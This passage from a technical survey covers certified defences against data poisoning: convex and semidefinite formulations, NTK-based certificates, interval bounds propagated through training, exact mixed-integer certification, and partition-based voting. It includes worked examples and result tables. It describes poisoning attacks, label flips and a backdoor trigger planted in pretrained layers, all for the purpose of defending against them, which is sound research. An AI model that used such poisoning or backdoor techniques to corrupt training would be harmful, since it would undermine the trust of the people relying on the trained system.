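Unless P = NP, no efficient training method always reaches the minimum that M describes, and no efficient relaxation is exact for every network and test input. These results concern exact answers on the hardest possible datasets, whereas a certificate needs only an upper bound that is good enough for one dataset. Researchers found useful certificates for SVMs despite similar hardness results, such as the one for choosing the worst labels to flip. No theorem mentioned here rules out a semidefinite certificate for poisoned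 networks.

The duality bound in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* also remains valid for networks, but it needs a function λ of the parameters that keeps the problem manageable. With one hidden layer, even a quadratic λ leads to a polynomial of degree four, because the updated weights contain products of weights and data. For each setting of the flags, a higher-order lifting would need a matrix with ten rows for a network with one hidden unit and one feature, and more than three billion rows for the network with 78,601 parameters.

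No one seems to have published a semidefinite certificate for poisoned network training, even for the smallest case. Sosnin and colleagues' integer program can describe a deep network's training exactly, but all their experiments use a single linear layer. Even there, with 100 training points and nine features, the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when five or fewer labels were flipped.

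## Networks with a convex or kernel formulation

The SVM certificates rely on training that always reaches the minimum of a convex problem. Some networks with one hidden layer have this property, and extremely wide networks and networks that train only their last layer have it in effect.

### Two-layer ReLU networks

Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that training a wide enough network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is equivalent to solving a convex problem. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) explain and build on this result in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*. The network's output is a sum of terms αⱼ max(0, ⟨uⱼ, x⟩), and training minimises a convex loss plus (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

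A ReLU unit is linear on the training points that switch it on and zero on the rest. The convex program therefore lists every possible pattern of active points. It gives each pattern i a vector vᵢ for units that add to the output and a vector wᵢ for units that subtract from it. The output at a training point x is the sum of ⟨vᵢ − wᵢ, x⟩ over the patterns in which x is active. Linear constraints ensure that each vector really produces its pattern, and the penalty becomes β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖). (Kuelbs and colleagues print β/2, but the two problems have the same minimum only with β.)

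With the usual ten clean points at 1 and −1, only two patterns matter, one where a unit is active on the positive points and one where it is active on the negative points. For β = 1 and the hinge loss, the solution is f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x.

The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions among the training points. A hundred points in general position have 200 patterns if the rank is 2, about 3.8 trillion if it is 10, and 2¹⁰⁰ if it is 100. In practice, people sample a few thousand patterns and ignore the rest. Kuelbs and colleagues report that this gives test accuracy at least as good as ordinary training. However, sampling removes the guarantee that the solution is the network's true optimum.

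For data of rank 2 the full program is small. This is consistent with Froese and Hertrich's proof that training is NP-hard even with two features, because that proof also covers networks too narrow for the convex program. The program requires at least as many hidden units as its solution has non-zero vectors.

### A semidefinite program for polynomial activations

If the units compute a quadratic function instead of a ReLU, the list of patterns is no longer needed. Kuelbs and colleagues use σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which roughly follows ReLU near zero. They require each uⱼ to have length 1 and add the penalty β Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

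The output then depends on the weights only through the sums Σ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, Σ αⱼuⱼ and Σ αⱼ. For d features, these fit into one matrix with d + 1 rows, and the output is linear in that matrix. Units with positive αⱼ go into a positive semidefinite matrix Z and the others into a second one, Z′, so the output depends on Z − Z′. Because each uⱼ has length 1, the first d diagonal entries of each matrix must add up to the last one, which is a linear constraint. The penalty is β times the sum of the last diagonal entries of Z and Z′.

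This program also uses lifting, but it doesn't have the gap of the 2006 SVM program, because a matrix of higher rank corresponds to a network with more hidden units. Bartan and Pilanci showed in 2021 how to turn any solution into a network with at most 2(d + 1) hidden units. On the ten clean points, the program returns σ(x) − σ(−x), which again equals x.

Kuelbs and colleagues extend the program to adversarial training, in which the network has to classify each training point correctly even if its features move by up to r. For fixed weights, the worst margin is the minimum of a quadratic function over a ball. A number m is a lower bound on that minimum exactly when some λ ≥ 0 makes

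margin(Δ) − m − λ(r² − ‖Δ‖²) ≥ 0 for every shift Δ,

and a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. So this step is exact too. On a breast cancer dataset, the largest test-time attack they tried left the adversarially trained network with 76% accuracy and the ordinary one with 15%. The attack took only a single gradient step, so stronger attacks might do more damage.

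### When the attacker chooses the training data

Adversarial training protects against altered test inputs. The learner sees clean data and chooses weights that work for every small change to it. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data first, and the learner fits whatever it receives. The features x then become unknowns along with Z, so terms in the network's output such as xᵀZx are no longer linear in the unknowns.

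Letting the attacker move second still gives a valid upper limit, as it did for Steinhardt and colleagues, and for polynomial networks that limit is easy to compute. Suppose the attacker adds a share ε of new points and a sphere filter with known centroids discards anything too far out. The allowed region for each label is then a ball, so the worst poisoned point is the worst shift of the centroid. The defender can minimise

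average clean loss + ε · (largest hinge loss in either ball)

by adding the two centroids to the adversarial program, each with its filter's radius. This is a single semidefinite program. Kuelbs and colleagues do not discuss poisoning, and nobody seems to have published this calculation, but it follows directly from the two earlier results. For the ten clean points with three added ones and a radius of 3, the limit is 0.9, the same as for the linear SVM and just as loose.

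The attacker also can't steer training into a bad local minimum if the defender solves the convex program. But the limit is uninformative if the network can fit the poison, which is likely unless the penalty is strong. With 784 pixels, the matrix Z − Z′ has about 308,000 free entries, far more than the 13,007 training images in MNIST-1-7. The method also fails if poison can move the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues handled that case with inner products between seven vectors, but xᵀZx is not one of those inner products.

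ReLU networks gain much less. Bai and colleagues gave an adversarial version of the convex ReLU program in 2022, but it requires that no unit switch on or off as an input moves within its ball. This is reasonable for small shifts, but in the example above, the allowed region for label −1 runs from −4 to 2. That region contains zero, where every unit switches, so the constraint forces all the weights to be zero.

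### Very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes a network with extremely wide hidden layers. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of two gradients, averaged over random starting weights. Each gradient is that of the network's output at one of the inputs, with respect to all the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other.

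In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that these gradients hardly change. The network then behaves like a linear model with the gradients as its features. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights becomes an SVM with the NTK as its kernel.

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and offsets, the kernel has a simple formula. In the ten-point example, its value is 4 when two inputs are both at 1 or both at −1, and 2/π ≈ 0.64 when one is at 1 and the other at −1. Training on one class therefore has little effect on the other.

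### Altered features: QPCert

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this equivalence to certify single predictions. Their method, QPCert, assumes that the attacker can shift the features of certain training examples by up to δ. It asks how far the output on a test input t can move towards the wrong class:

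minimise over the shifted data: s · Σᵢ yᵢαᵢQ(t, i), where α solves the SVM's dual problem on those data.

Here s is the sign of the original prediction, and Q(t, i) is the kernel between the test input and training example i. If the minimum is above zero, no allowed attack can change the prediction. The minimisation is a bilevel problem because it contains another optimisation problem, the training of the SVM.

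The first step replaces training with its KKT conditions, which is exact because the SVM is convex. With multipliers between 0 and C, the conditions for each training example are

marginᵢ − 1 = uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0, with uᵢ and vᵢ non-negative.

Two flags per example record which of the earlier margin groups it falls into, and constraints with a large constant enforce that assignment. Such constants are usually hard to set safely, but here the limits on α and on the kernel give valid values that are fairly small.

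The remaining difficulty is the product of each multiplier αⱼ with a kernel entry, since the attacker influences both. Gosch and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for every kernel entry, and require only that the product lie between αⱼ times the lower limit and αⱼ times the upper one. The resulting mixed-integer linear program is sound but not complete, because it lets each entry vary independently. Suppose one training point lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the test input is 1 and the kernel is the ordinary product. The point's kernel entry with itself is then between 0.81 and 1.21, and its entry with the test input is between 0.9 and 1.1. The program allows 1.21 for the first and 0.9 for the second, although no single position of the point produces both.

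The number of flags grows with the number of labelled examples, so Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on graphs with few labels. Their main dataset has 1,235 scientific papers in two classes, linked by citations, with 20 labelled for training. Each paper's features are 384 numbers that a pretrained language model computed from its abstract. Graph neural networks classify a paper using its own features and those of the papers linked to it.

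Certifying one prediction usually took between a few seconds and a minute. On the full dataset, with seven classes and 140 labelled papers, it took up to ten hours. QPCert could certify some predictions even when the attacker could shift all the labelled papers. Networks that used the citation links had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignored them. Gosch and colleagues also ran a gradient attack through the training process. Its results were close to the certified limits for small δ but well short of them for larger δ. That gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

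### Flipped labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the kernel is a known matrix and the certificate can be exact. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, start from the same KKT conditions, but now the unknown labels multiply the multipliers. A label can only be −1 or +1, so McCormick bounds, which were loose for the relaxed flags in the online certificate, describe this product without any error. For a label y and z = αy, they are

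−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α.

Setting y = 1 forces z = α, and y = −1 forces z = −α. The full program has three binary variables per labelled example and is sound and complete for an infinitely wide network.

On the two-class citation data, flipping one of the 20 labels could do considerable damage. The share of predictions that were both correct and certified against one flip was 79.1% for the best graph network, 52.8% for the worst and 22.7% for a plain network.

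In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper. A real attacker must choose one set for all of them, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify a whole test set at once. The table shows the share of 50 test predictions that stay the same under the worst single attack. GCN is a standard graph network, and SGC is a version of it without the ReLU.

| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
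|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Plain network | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

With four flips, an attacker could change any one prediction, but no single set of four flips changed more than 60% of the predictions for the main graph networks. A fifth flip made almost no further difference, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why. A prediction counts as unchanged whether or not it is correct.

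### Why these certificates use integer programs

A semidefinite relaxation of either problem would still be sound. But training an SVM sorts every example into one of a few cases, and a relaxation would let an example be split between cases, as the flags were in the 2006 program. An integer program keeps the cases separate. With 20 labelled examples and 60 flags, branch and bound is fast enough, and it gives an exact answer for flipped labels.

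Lifting would not solve the scaling problem either, because the lifted matrix for 1,000 labelled examples would have several thousand rows and millions of distinct entries. Lifting could help with QPCert's loose kernel limits, since a true kernel matrix is always positive semidefinite and the integer program does not require this. But the products of multipliers and kernel entries would still need a relaxation.

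### Certifying labels in polynomial time

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) removes the integer program by choosing a very small C, which means heavy regularisation. If the absolute values in each row of the training kernel matrix add up to at most 1/C, no margin can exceed 1, whatever the labels, so every multiplier equals C. The output is then C times a weighted vote, in which training example i votes for its label with weight Q(t, i).

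The worst attack is now easy to find, because it flips the labels that contribute most to the prediction until the prediction changes. In the ten-point example, the kernel entries add up to 23.2 for each point, so C can be at most 0.043. For a test input at 1, the five positive points contribute 4 each and the five negative points subtract 0.64 each, for a total of 16.8. Each flipped positive label lowers this total by 8. Two flips leave 0.8 and three make it negative, so the prediction is safe against up to two flips.

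The method scales to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. It certified some correct predictions there against 1,000 flipped labels, while an earlier voting method certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive at such a small C.

However, the certified model is much simpler than a typical neural network. For CIFAR-10, it takes image features from a separate pretrained network and feeds them to a wide hidden layer without a non-linear activation. Its kernel is therefore essentially an inner product of features. With equal multipliers, the classifier compares a test image with the sum of each class's training features. The pretrained network does most of the image recognition, and the certificate does not cover it.

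### From infinite to finite width

All these guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest hidden layer has w units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The certificates do not include a value for the constant. The factor ln(w)/√w is 0.22 for 1,000 units, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million.

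A finite network therefore needs a safety margin. In the ten-point example, the SVM's output after two flips is 0.8 times 0.043, or about 0.035. If the constant were 1, the certificate would carry over only to networks with more than 100,000 hidden units. The bound also has to hold for every dataset the attacker could produce, not just the clean one. It applies to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, but practical networks get much of their strength from learning new features during training.

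### Gradient descent on poisoned data

Another line of theory studies finite networks directly. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask how much poisoning ordinary stochastic gradient descent can tolerate with no defence at all. For convex problems, they treat poisoning as an error added to each gradient. If the parameters have length at most D, clean gradients have size about G and no error exceeds B, then after T steps the expected loss on clean data is above its minimum by at most

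5D(G + B)/(2√T) + 2D · (total size of the errors)/T.

If D, G and B all equal 1 and training runs for 10,000 steps, the first term is 0.05. Corrupting 1% of the gradients by the full amount adds 0.02, and corrupting 10% adds 0.2. More training shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same if the attacker controls a constant share of the data. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

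For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, Wang and colleagues assume that the clean data are separable with a margin γ in the feature space of the infinitely wide network. In one of their theorems, the attacker can shift each example's features by a limited amount, with a total shift of S over n examples. The average test error during training then falls roughly as 1/(γ²√n), but only if the network's width is between 1/γ⁸ and n/(γ⁴S²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.5, 10,000 examples and a total shift of 10, that range is 256 to 1,600 units. At a total shift of 25, the range closes and the theorem no longer applies.

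The upper limit on width is surprising, because theory for clean data usually favours wider networks. In experiments with poisoned training data, accuracy on clean test data also rose with width and then fell, which suggests that the limit is not just a by-product of the proof. This is consistent with the NTK certificates, which check particular predictions of an infinitely wide network and don't compare its robustness with that of a narrower one. But widening a network to make a certificate apply may also make the network easier to poison.

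### Frozen features

The simplest way to use SVM guarantees with a deep network is to keep all the pretrained layers fixed and train only an SVM on their output. That output is an ordinary feature vector, so the earlier certificates apply. Steinhardt and colleagues' Dogfish test and the online certificates for images and ratings both used features of this type.

A certificate computed on features extends to some attacks on the raw inputs more easily than to others. Flipped labels leave the features unchanged, so the certificate applies directly. For added points, the defender can apply a sphere filter to the features, and the certificate then covers every input that passes. Small changes to an input are harder to handle because they may cause large changes in the features. For example, QPCert's δ limits how far the 384 numbers representing a paper can move, but doesn't limit how many words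 of its abstract an attacker may rewrite.

All of this assumes that the attacker did not influence the pretrained layers. Suppose those layers output x for ordinary inputs, but poisoned pretraining has made them output −x whenever a trigger is present. An SVM trained on the ten clean points still learns w = 1, and with a suitable filter the defender can still prove that one added point does no harm. The proof is correct, but the classifier gets every triggered input wrong. A certificate for a single triggered input would show only that tampering with the SVM's training data can't change the wrong answer.

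Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the attacker can change. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use layers that learned from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, which is safe against an attacker who only flips labels but not against one who can also alter the images. Kuelbs and colleagues used their convex programs to retrain the last two layers of an image classifier, which would not have removed the effects of poison in the data used to train the earlier layers. To cover pretraining as well, a certificate must follow the training of all the layers at their actual width.

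## Bounding every model that poisoned training could produce

Training a network is a definite calculation that starts from given weights, then repeatedly computes a gradient and takes a step. A certifier can follow the same calculation while bounding every quantity that the attacker's changes could affect. This gives bounds on the reachable set, which is all the weights that training could end with under any allowed change to the data. If all those weights give a test input the same label, no allowed attack can change that prediction. This works even if training doesn't find a global minimum, so it also covers deep networks, early stopping and runs that get stuck.

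The exact set of reachable weights is usually too complicated to compute, so certifiers use a larger, simpler set that contains it. This is sound, but the larger set also includes weights that no attack could produce. If some of those misclassify the test input, certification fails even if the prediction is safe.

### A box around the weights

In the simplest version, every weight has its own lower and upper limit, and together these limits form a box. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced this approach for attackers who can alter a limited number of examples. Sosnin and colleagues extended it the following year in *Abstract Gradient Training*. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. Each training step then has four parts:

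1. Pass the intervals for the inputs and weights forward through the network to get limits on its output.
2. Work backwards to get limits on each example's gradient, once for the original example and once for a poisoned version.
3. Average the gradients. For each weight separately, assume that the attacker picks the n examples that push the average furthest up, and then the n that push it furthest down.
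4. Update the box. The new lower limit is the old one minus the learning rate times the highest average gradient, and the new upper limit uses the lowest.

An attacker who can insert arbitrary examples could make the gradient as large as they like, so training has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The certificate applies only to training with this clipping.

The third part assumes a stronger attacker than a real one, because it allows different poisoned examples for different weights. It also allows n poisoned examples in every batch, because an attacker with n in total might have all of them land in the same batch. Over 100 batches, this allows up to 100n poisoned examples.

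The forward pass can use CROWN instead of interval limits. CROWN bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input. It gave tighter limits than plain intervals on deeper networks but looser ones on wide, shallow networks, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both and keep the tighter limits. With plain intervals, certified training usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

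### Two steps by hand

Take the model f(x) = wx and the usual ten clean points at 1 and −1. Training minimises the squared error (wx − y)² from w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.25, using all ten points in every step. The attacker may flip one label. At weight w, a clean point has gradient 2(w − 1) and a point with a flipped label has gradient 2(w + 1).

In the first step w is exactly 0, so these gradients are −2 and 2. The average is −2 without a flip and −1.6 with one, which gives a box from 0.4 to 0.5, and training can produce both endpoints.

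In the second step, w could be anywhere in that box, so a clean point's gradient lies between −1.2 and −1.0, and a flipped point's lies between 2.8 and 3.0. The lowest possible average is −1.2, and the highest is −0.6, from nine points at −1.0 and one at 3.0. The new box runs from 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55 to 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8, but training can actually reach only the weights 0.6 and 0.75.

The upper limit of 0.8 is too high because it combines a starting weight of 0.5 with the gradient at a weight of 0.4. Every later step makes the same mistake on a wider box:

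| Steps | Weights that training can reach | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.78, 0.97 | 0.21 to 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.79, 0.98 | −0.15 to 1.93 |

For a test input at x = 1, the certificate holds for five steps. From the sixth step on, the box includes negative weights, so certification fails even though no flip could change the prediction. After ten steps the box is more than 11 wide, while the two real outcomes are never more than 0.2 apart.

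*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) analyses this problem for its own interval method. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the box can never shrink. The paper also shows, in a simplified convex setting, that certified training can start to diverge once the box contains the optimum. It recommends few training steps and a small learning rate.

FullCert assumes an attacker who can slightly shift every feature of every training example and of the test input. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of two interleaving half-circles, it certified 75% of test predictions as correct for shifts of up to 0.001. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it certified 60% for shifts of up to 0.0001, while random guessing would get about 50% of these digits right. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level.

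### Results with large batches

Sosnin and colleagues obtained more useful guarantees by training with very large batches, which dilute the poisoned examples, and making only a few passes through the data. The table shows their main tests.

| Task | Part trained under the certificate | Batch size, passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Whole network, one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000, one | Informative limit on the error even with bounded changes to every example |
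| MNIST digits | Linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000, three | Non-trivial certified accuracy for small numbers of flipped labels |
| Retinal scans | Dense layer of a small convolutional network | 6,000, two | About 600 wrong labels per batch cancel the guaranteed benefit of fine-tuning |
| Steering angles | Dense layers of PilotNet, a driving network | 10,000, two | Error limit rises with the number of altered labels, at a rate that depends strongly on the size of the changes |

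In the retinal test, the network first trained on scans without drusen, a type of abnormality, and then on batches that were half drusen scans. The 600 wrong labels cover 20% of the drusen scans in a batch. When the attacker could change only the images, shifting about 500 of them by more than 0.02 had the same effect. On MNIST, a voting method gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested.

The two image networks had fixed convolutional layers, so their certificates assume clean pretraining, as certificates for an SVM on frozen features do. The household test covered a whole network, but the bounds loosened as the network became wider or deeper. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

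### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids the mistake in the hand calculation by treating each training step as a single optimisation problem. In the example, the new weight is 0.5w + 0.5 without a flip and 0.5w + 0.4 with one. Because w has the same value everywhere it appears in the step, a box from 0.4 to 0.5 leads to exactly the right box, from 0.6 to 0.75. Each step halves the old width and adds 0.1, so the box never gets wider than 0.2.

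For a network, the program has the same flags and products of unknowns as the two training steps written out earlier, so it is a mixed-integer bilinear program. The solver minimises and then maximises each weight, and these bounds form the box for the next step.

The gain starts in the forward pass. In an example from the paper, two inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂). Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, which gives an output range of −4 to 2. The exact range is −4 to 0, because the second term is never smaller than the first.

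On Two-Moons, with 100 training points and a network of 102 parameters, this made a clear difference only for the largest shifts. The table shows the share of test predictions that each method certified as correct when the attacker could shift every feature of every training point:

| Largest shift | Sosnin, Müller and colleagues | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
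| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The paper also reports a far smaller spread between runs for MIBP-Cert than for FullCert, 0.06 against 11.2 at the largest shift. These figures are probably in different units. With 200 test points, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, so a spread of 0.06 points is implausible.

On breast cancer data with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% at a shift of 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At a shift of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

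An integer program can also describe changes that don't fit a simple size limit. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 older adults to examine what would happen if some respondents had rated their mental health one level too high. They certified that 91.5% of test predictions would stay the same. The classifier was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of the stable predictions were wrong.

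The main drawback is computing time. One pass through the Two-Moons data took about 19 seconds at the smallest shift, while the interval methods took a few hundredths of a second. Each step requires solving two optimisation problems per weight, or 204 for this network. The network with 78,601 parameters would require more than 157,000, each far larger.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps keep the box stable if the loss is convex, and they saw no divergence in practice. But the box can grow even when every individual training run is stable. Consider linear regression on three features, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the others. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, each new weight is 0.5 times its old value, minus 0.45 times each of the other two, plus a constant. The distance between any two training runs shrinks by at least 5% per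 step. Yet a box with equal sides becomes 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.4 times as wide per step, even with exact steps, because it includes combinations of weights that no run produces together.

### All of training in one program

One solution is to leave out the boxes between steps and write all of training as one program. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on an SVM with ten parameters, 128 training points and 14 training steps, where the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the width of the final box, summed over all ten parameters.

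| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Whole training, flags and products relaxed | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Whole training, only flags relaxed | 201.9 | 9.2 hours |
| Whole training, only products relaxed | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Whole training, exact | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each step exactly cut the width of the interval bounds by less than half. Most of the remaining slack came from enclosing the possible parameters in a box again after every step. The exact program was also faster than some of its relaxations because its tighter constraints let the solver discard more combinations.

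The researchers checked the exact limits by training on all 128 possible single flips, and every limit matched a real outcome. For one flip, this brute-force check is easier than solving an integer program. The integer program becomes worthwhile when there are too many combinations to try, or when the attacker can change features by any amount within a range.

The final box still contains combinations of weights that no attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Sosnin and colleagues, removes this last source of slack by adding the test predictions to the same program. Each training example has a flag that is 1 if the attacker changes it, and at most n flags can be 1. Further constraints describe the forward pass, the gradient and the weight update at every step. Each test example has a flag for its predicted label, and the solver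 maximises the number of errors.

This also limits the total poison across all batches. Suppose the ten points in the hand calculation come in two batches of five and the attacker can flip one label in total. A method that allows one flip per batch gives a lower limit of 0.45 for the weight after two steps, but with only one flip overall, the lowest possible weight is 0.55.

Solving the program to the end gives both the worst attack and an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time, its best solution so far is still a real attack, and the bound it has proved is a valid certificate. To find strong attacks sooner, the method also runs a search that swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones and retrains many candidate models in parallel. It also uses tighter values for the large constants that link flags to test predictions.

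All the tests used a single linear layer:

- On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, there were 80 training points, 20 test points and four features. The attacker could replace eight points with arbitrary ones. The improvements above greatly reduced the time needed to prove that an attack was optimal.
- On a diabetes dataset with 320 training points, the attacker could shift 50 target values by up to 0.5 to disrupt training. The best attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.
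- Halfmoons, another set of interleaving half-circles, is the 100-point test mentioned earlier, in which the solver could prove attacks optimal within an hour only for up to five flipped labels.

For up to about four flips, the added search can prove optimality on its own by trying every combination, roughly four million in all, so the integer program was clearly necessary only at five flips. With six or more, the integer program still gave a valid certificate, but not an exact one. Incomplete methods such as interval bounds certified 0% of test predictions in all these settings, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets.

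These tests show that exact certification is possible in principle, but not yet for neural networks, because each hidden layer would add a flag for every unit, example and training step.

### Fixed starting weights and data order

All these certificates assume that the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate would be the same with and without the attack. A certificate therefore covers one training run, and a defender who retrains with a different random seed needs a new one. A certificate can allow a range for each initial weight instead of a single value, but interval methods then magnify the uncertainty. In the hand calculation, the width of any initial range would grow 7.6-fold in five steps.

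The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the seed and the order. If the attacker doesn't know the order and the poisoned examples fall into batches at random, Sosnin and colleagues suggest that the defender instead estimate how many are likely to land in one batch. This is less pessimistic, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

Unlike the certificates of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, these don't require clean data. If the attacker replaced at most n examples, the clean dataset is within n replacements of the defender's. A certificate for the defender's dataset therefore guarantees that clean training would have given the same prediction. If the attacker only added examples, the defender can use a certificate against removing n examples. Among the attacks that Sosnin and colleagues compared on 3,000 half-moon points, removal gave the tightest bounds.

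### Could semidefinite relaxations tighten the bounds?

Sosnin and colleagues tried linear, quadratic and integer programs, but not semidefinite ones. There is no published test of semidefinite programs for this task, so how well they would work can only be inferred from results for other methods.

The results for the ten-parameter SVM suggest that handling products better would not help much on its own. Relaxing only the products increased the total width from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing only the flags increased it to 201.9. A semidefinite program that still let the flags take any value from 0 to 1 could not bring the width below about 201.9, unless time limits inflated that figure. It would also need the diagonal constraint from the 2006 SVM program, and nobody knows how quickly the gaps this constraint leaves would add up over many training steps.

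The computation would also be slow. Lifting all 14 steps of the SVM's training would require a matrix with at least 1,165 rows: 128 for the attacker's flags, 896 for the hinge loss, 140 for the weights and one for the constant. By the earlier estimate for general-purpose solvers, one iteration would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a week at 10¹² operations a second. The exact integer program took 54 minutes in total. Each training step depends directly only on the one before, and a solver that used this structure would need much less time, but it would have to be far faster than a general-purpose solver to compete with the integer program.

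A more promising use of semidefinite programming might be to replace the box with an ellipsoid, which can follow correlations between weights. In the three-feature regression, a ball around the weights shrinks by at least 5% per step before the effect of new poison, while the box grows by 40%. Semidefinite programming is a standard way to find a small ellipsoid that contains a given set. For a network, the certifier would also have to bound the effect of units switching on or off, which could lose much of the advantage. An ellipsoid also needs a matrix with one row per parameter, so the method would probably suit only small models or the last layer of a larger one.

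## Voting, randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Certificates that follow every step of training quickly become loose, except for small models and short training runs. The defender can instead change the learner so that each training example affects only a small part of it. The resulting certificate doesn't require analysing the networks inside the learner and, unlike Sever's guarantee, needs no assumptions about the clean data.

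### One partition, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one network on each. The networks vote on each input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

A hash function assigns each example to a partition using only the example itself, so adding or removing other examples can't move it to a different one. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Training also has to be deterministic, with sorted data and fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same network.

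The certificate holds because adding or removing one example changes only one partition, and so at most one network. At worst, that network switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by 2. After r changes, the lead has fallen by at most 2r. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead was greater than 2r, or equal to 2r when ties go to the winner.

Suppose 50 networks vote 32 to 18. The lead is 14, so seven changes can at worst produce a tie. The prediction is safe against seven changes if ties go to the original winner and against six otherwise. An altered example can count as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different partition from the old one. A guarantee against seven changes therefore covers seven added points but only three arbitrary alterations.

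The certificate doesn't require a convex loss, a global minimum or bounded features, and it holds even if the attacker knows the partitions and the seeds. Like the bounds on reachable weights, it doesn't require clean data. It also works for backdoors, since the defender can compute it for an input that contains the trigger.

The idea also extends beyond independent examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs by putting each edge or label in exactly one partition. This requires only that changing one item doesn't move any other item to a different partition.

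### The cost in accuracy

Each network is trained on only a fraction of the data, which greatly reduces accuracy on difficult tasks. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on all 50,000 images can easily exceed 90% accuracy. The last column gives the largest number of additions or removals against which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

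| Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are networks, so adding networks raises the limit. But each network then has less data to train on, and the networks agree less often. With 1,000 networks, the combined vote classified fewer than half the images correctly, even without poison. The handwritten digits in MNIST are much easier to learn from a few examples. There, 1,200 networks with about 50 images each had a combined accuracy of 95.9%, and the median certificate covered 448 changes.

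As in the single-prediction certificates for graph networks, the attacker here may use different poison for each test image. Requiring one poisoned dataset for all the images makes little difference for very small attacks. With 50 networks and a single change, 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images were certified one by one, and the accuracy certified for the whole test set was 68.8%.

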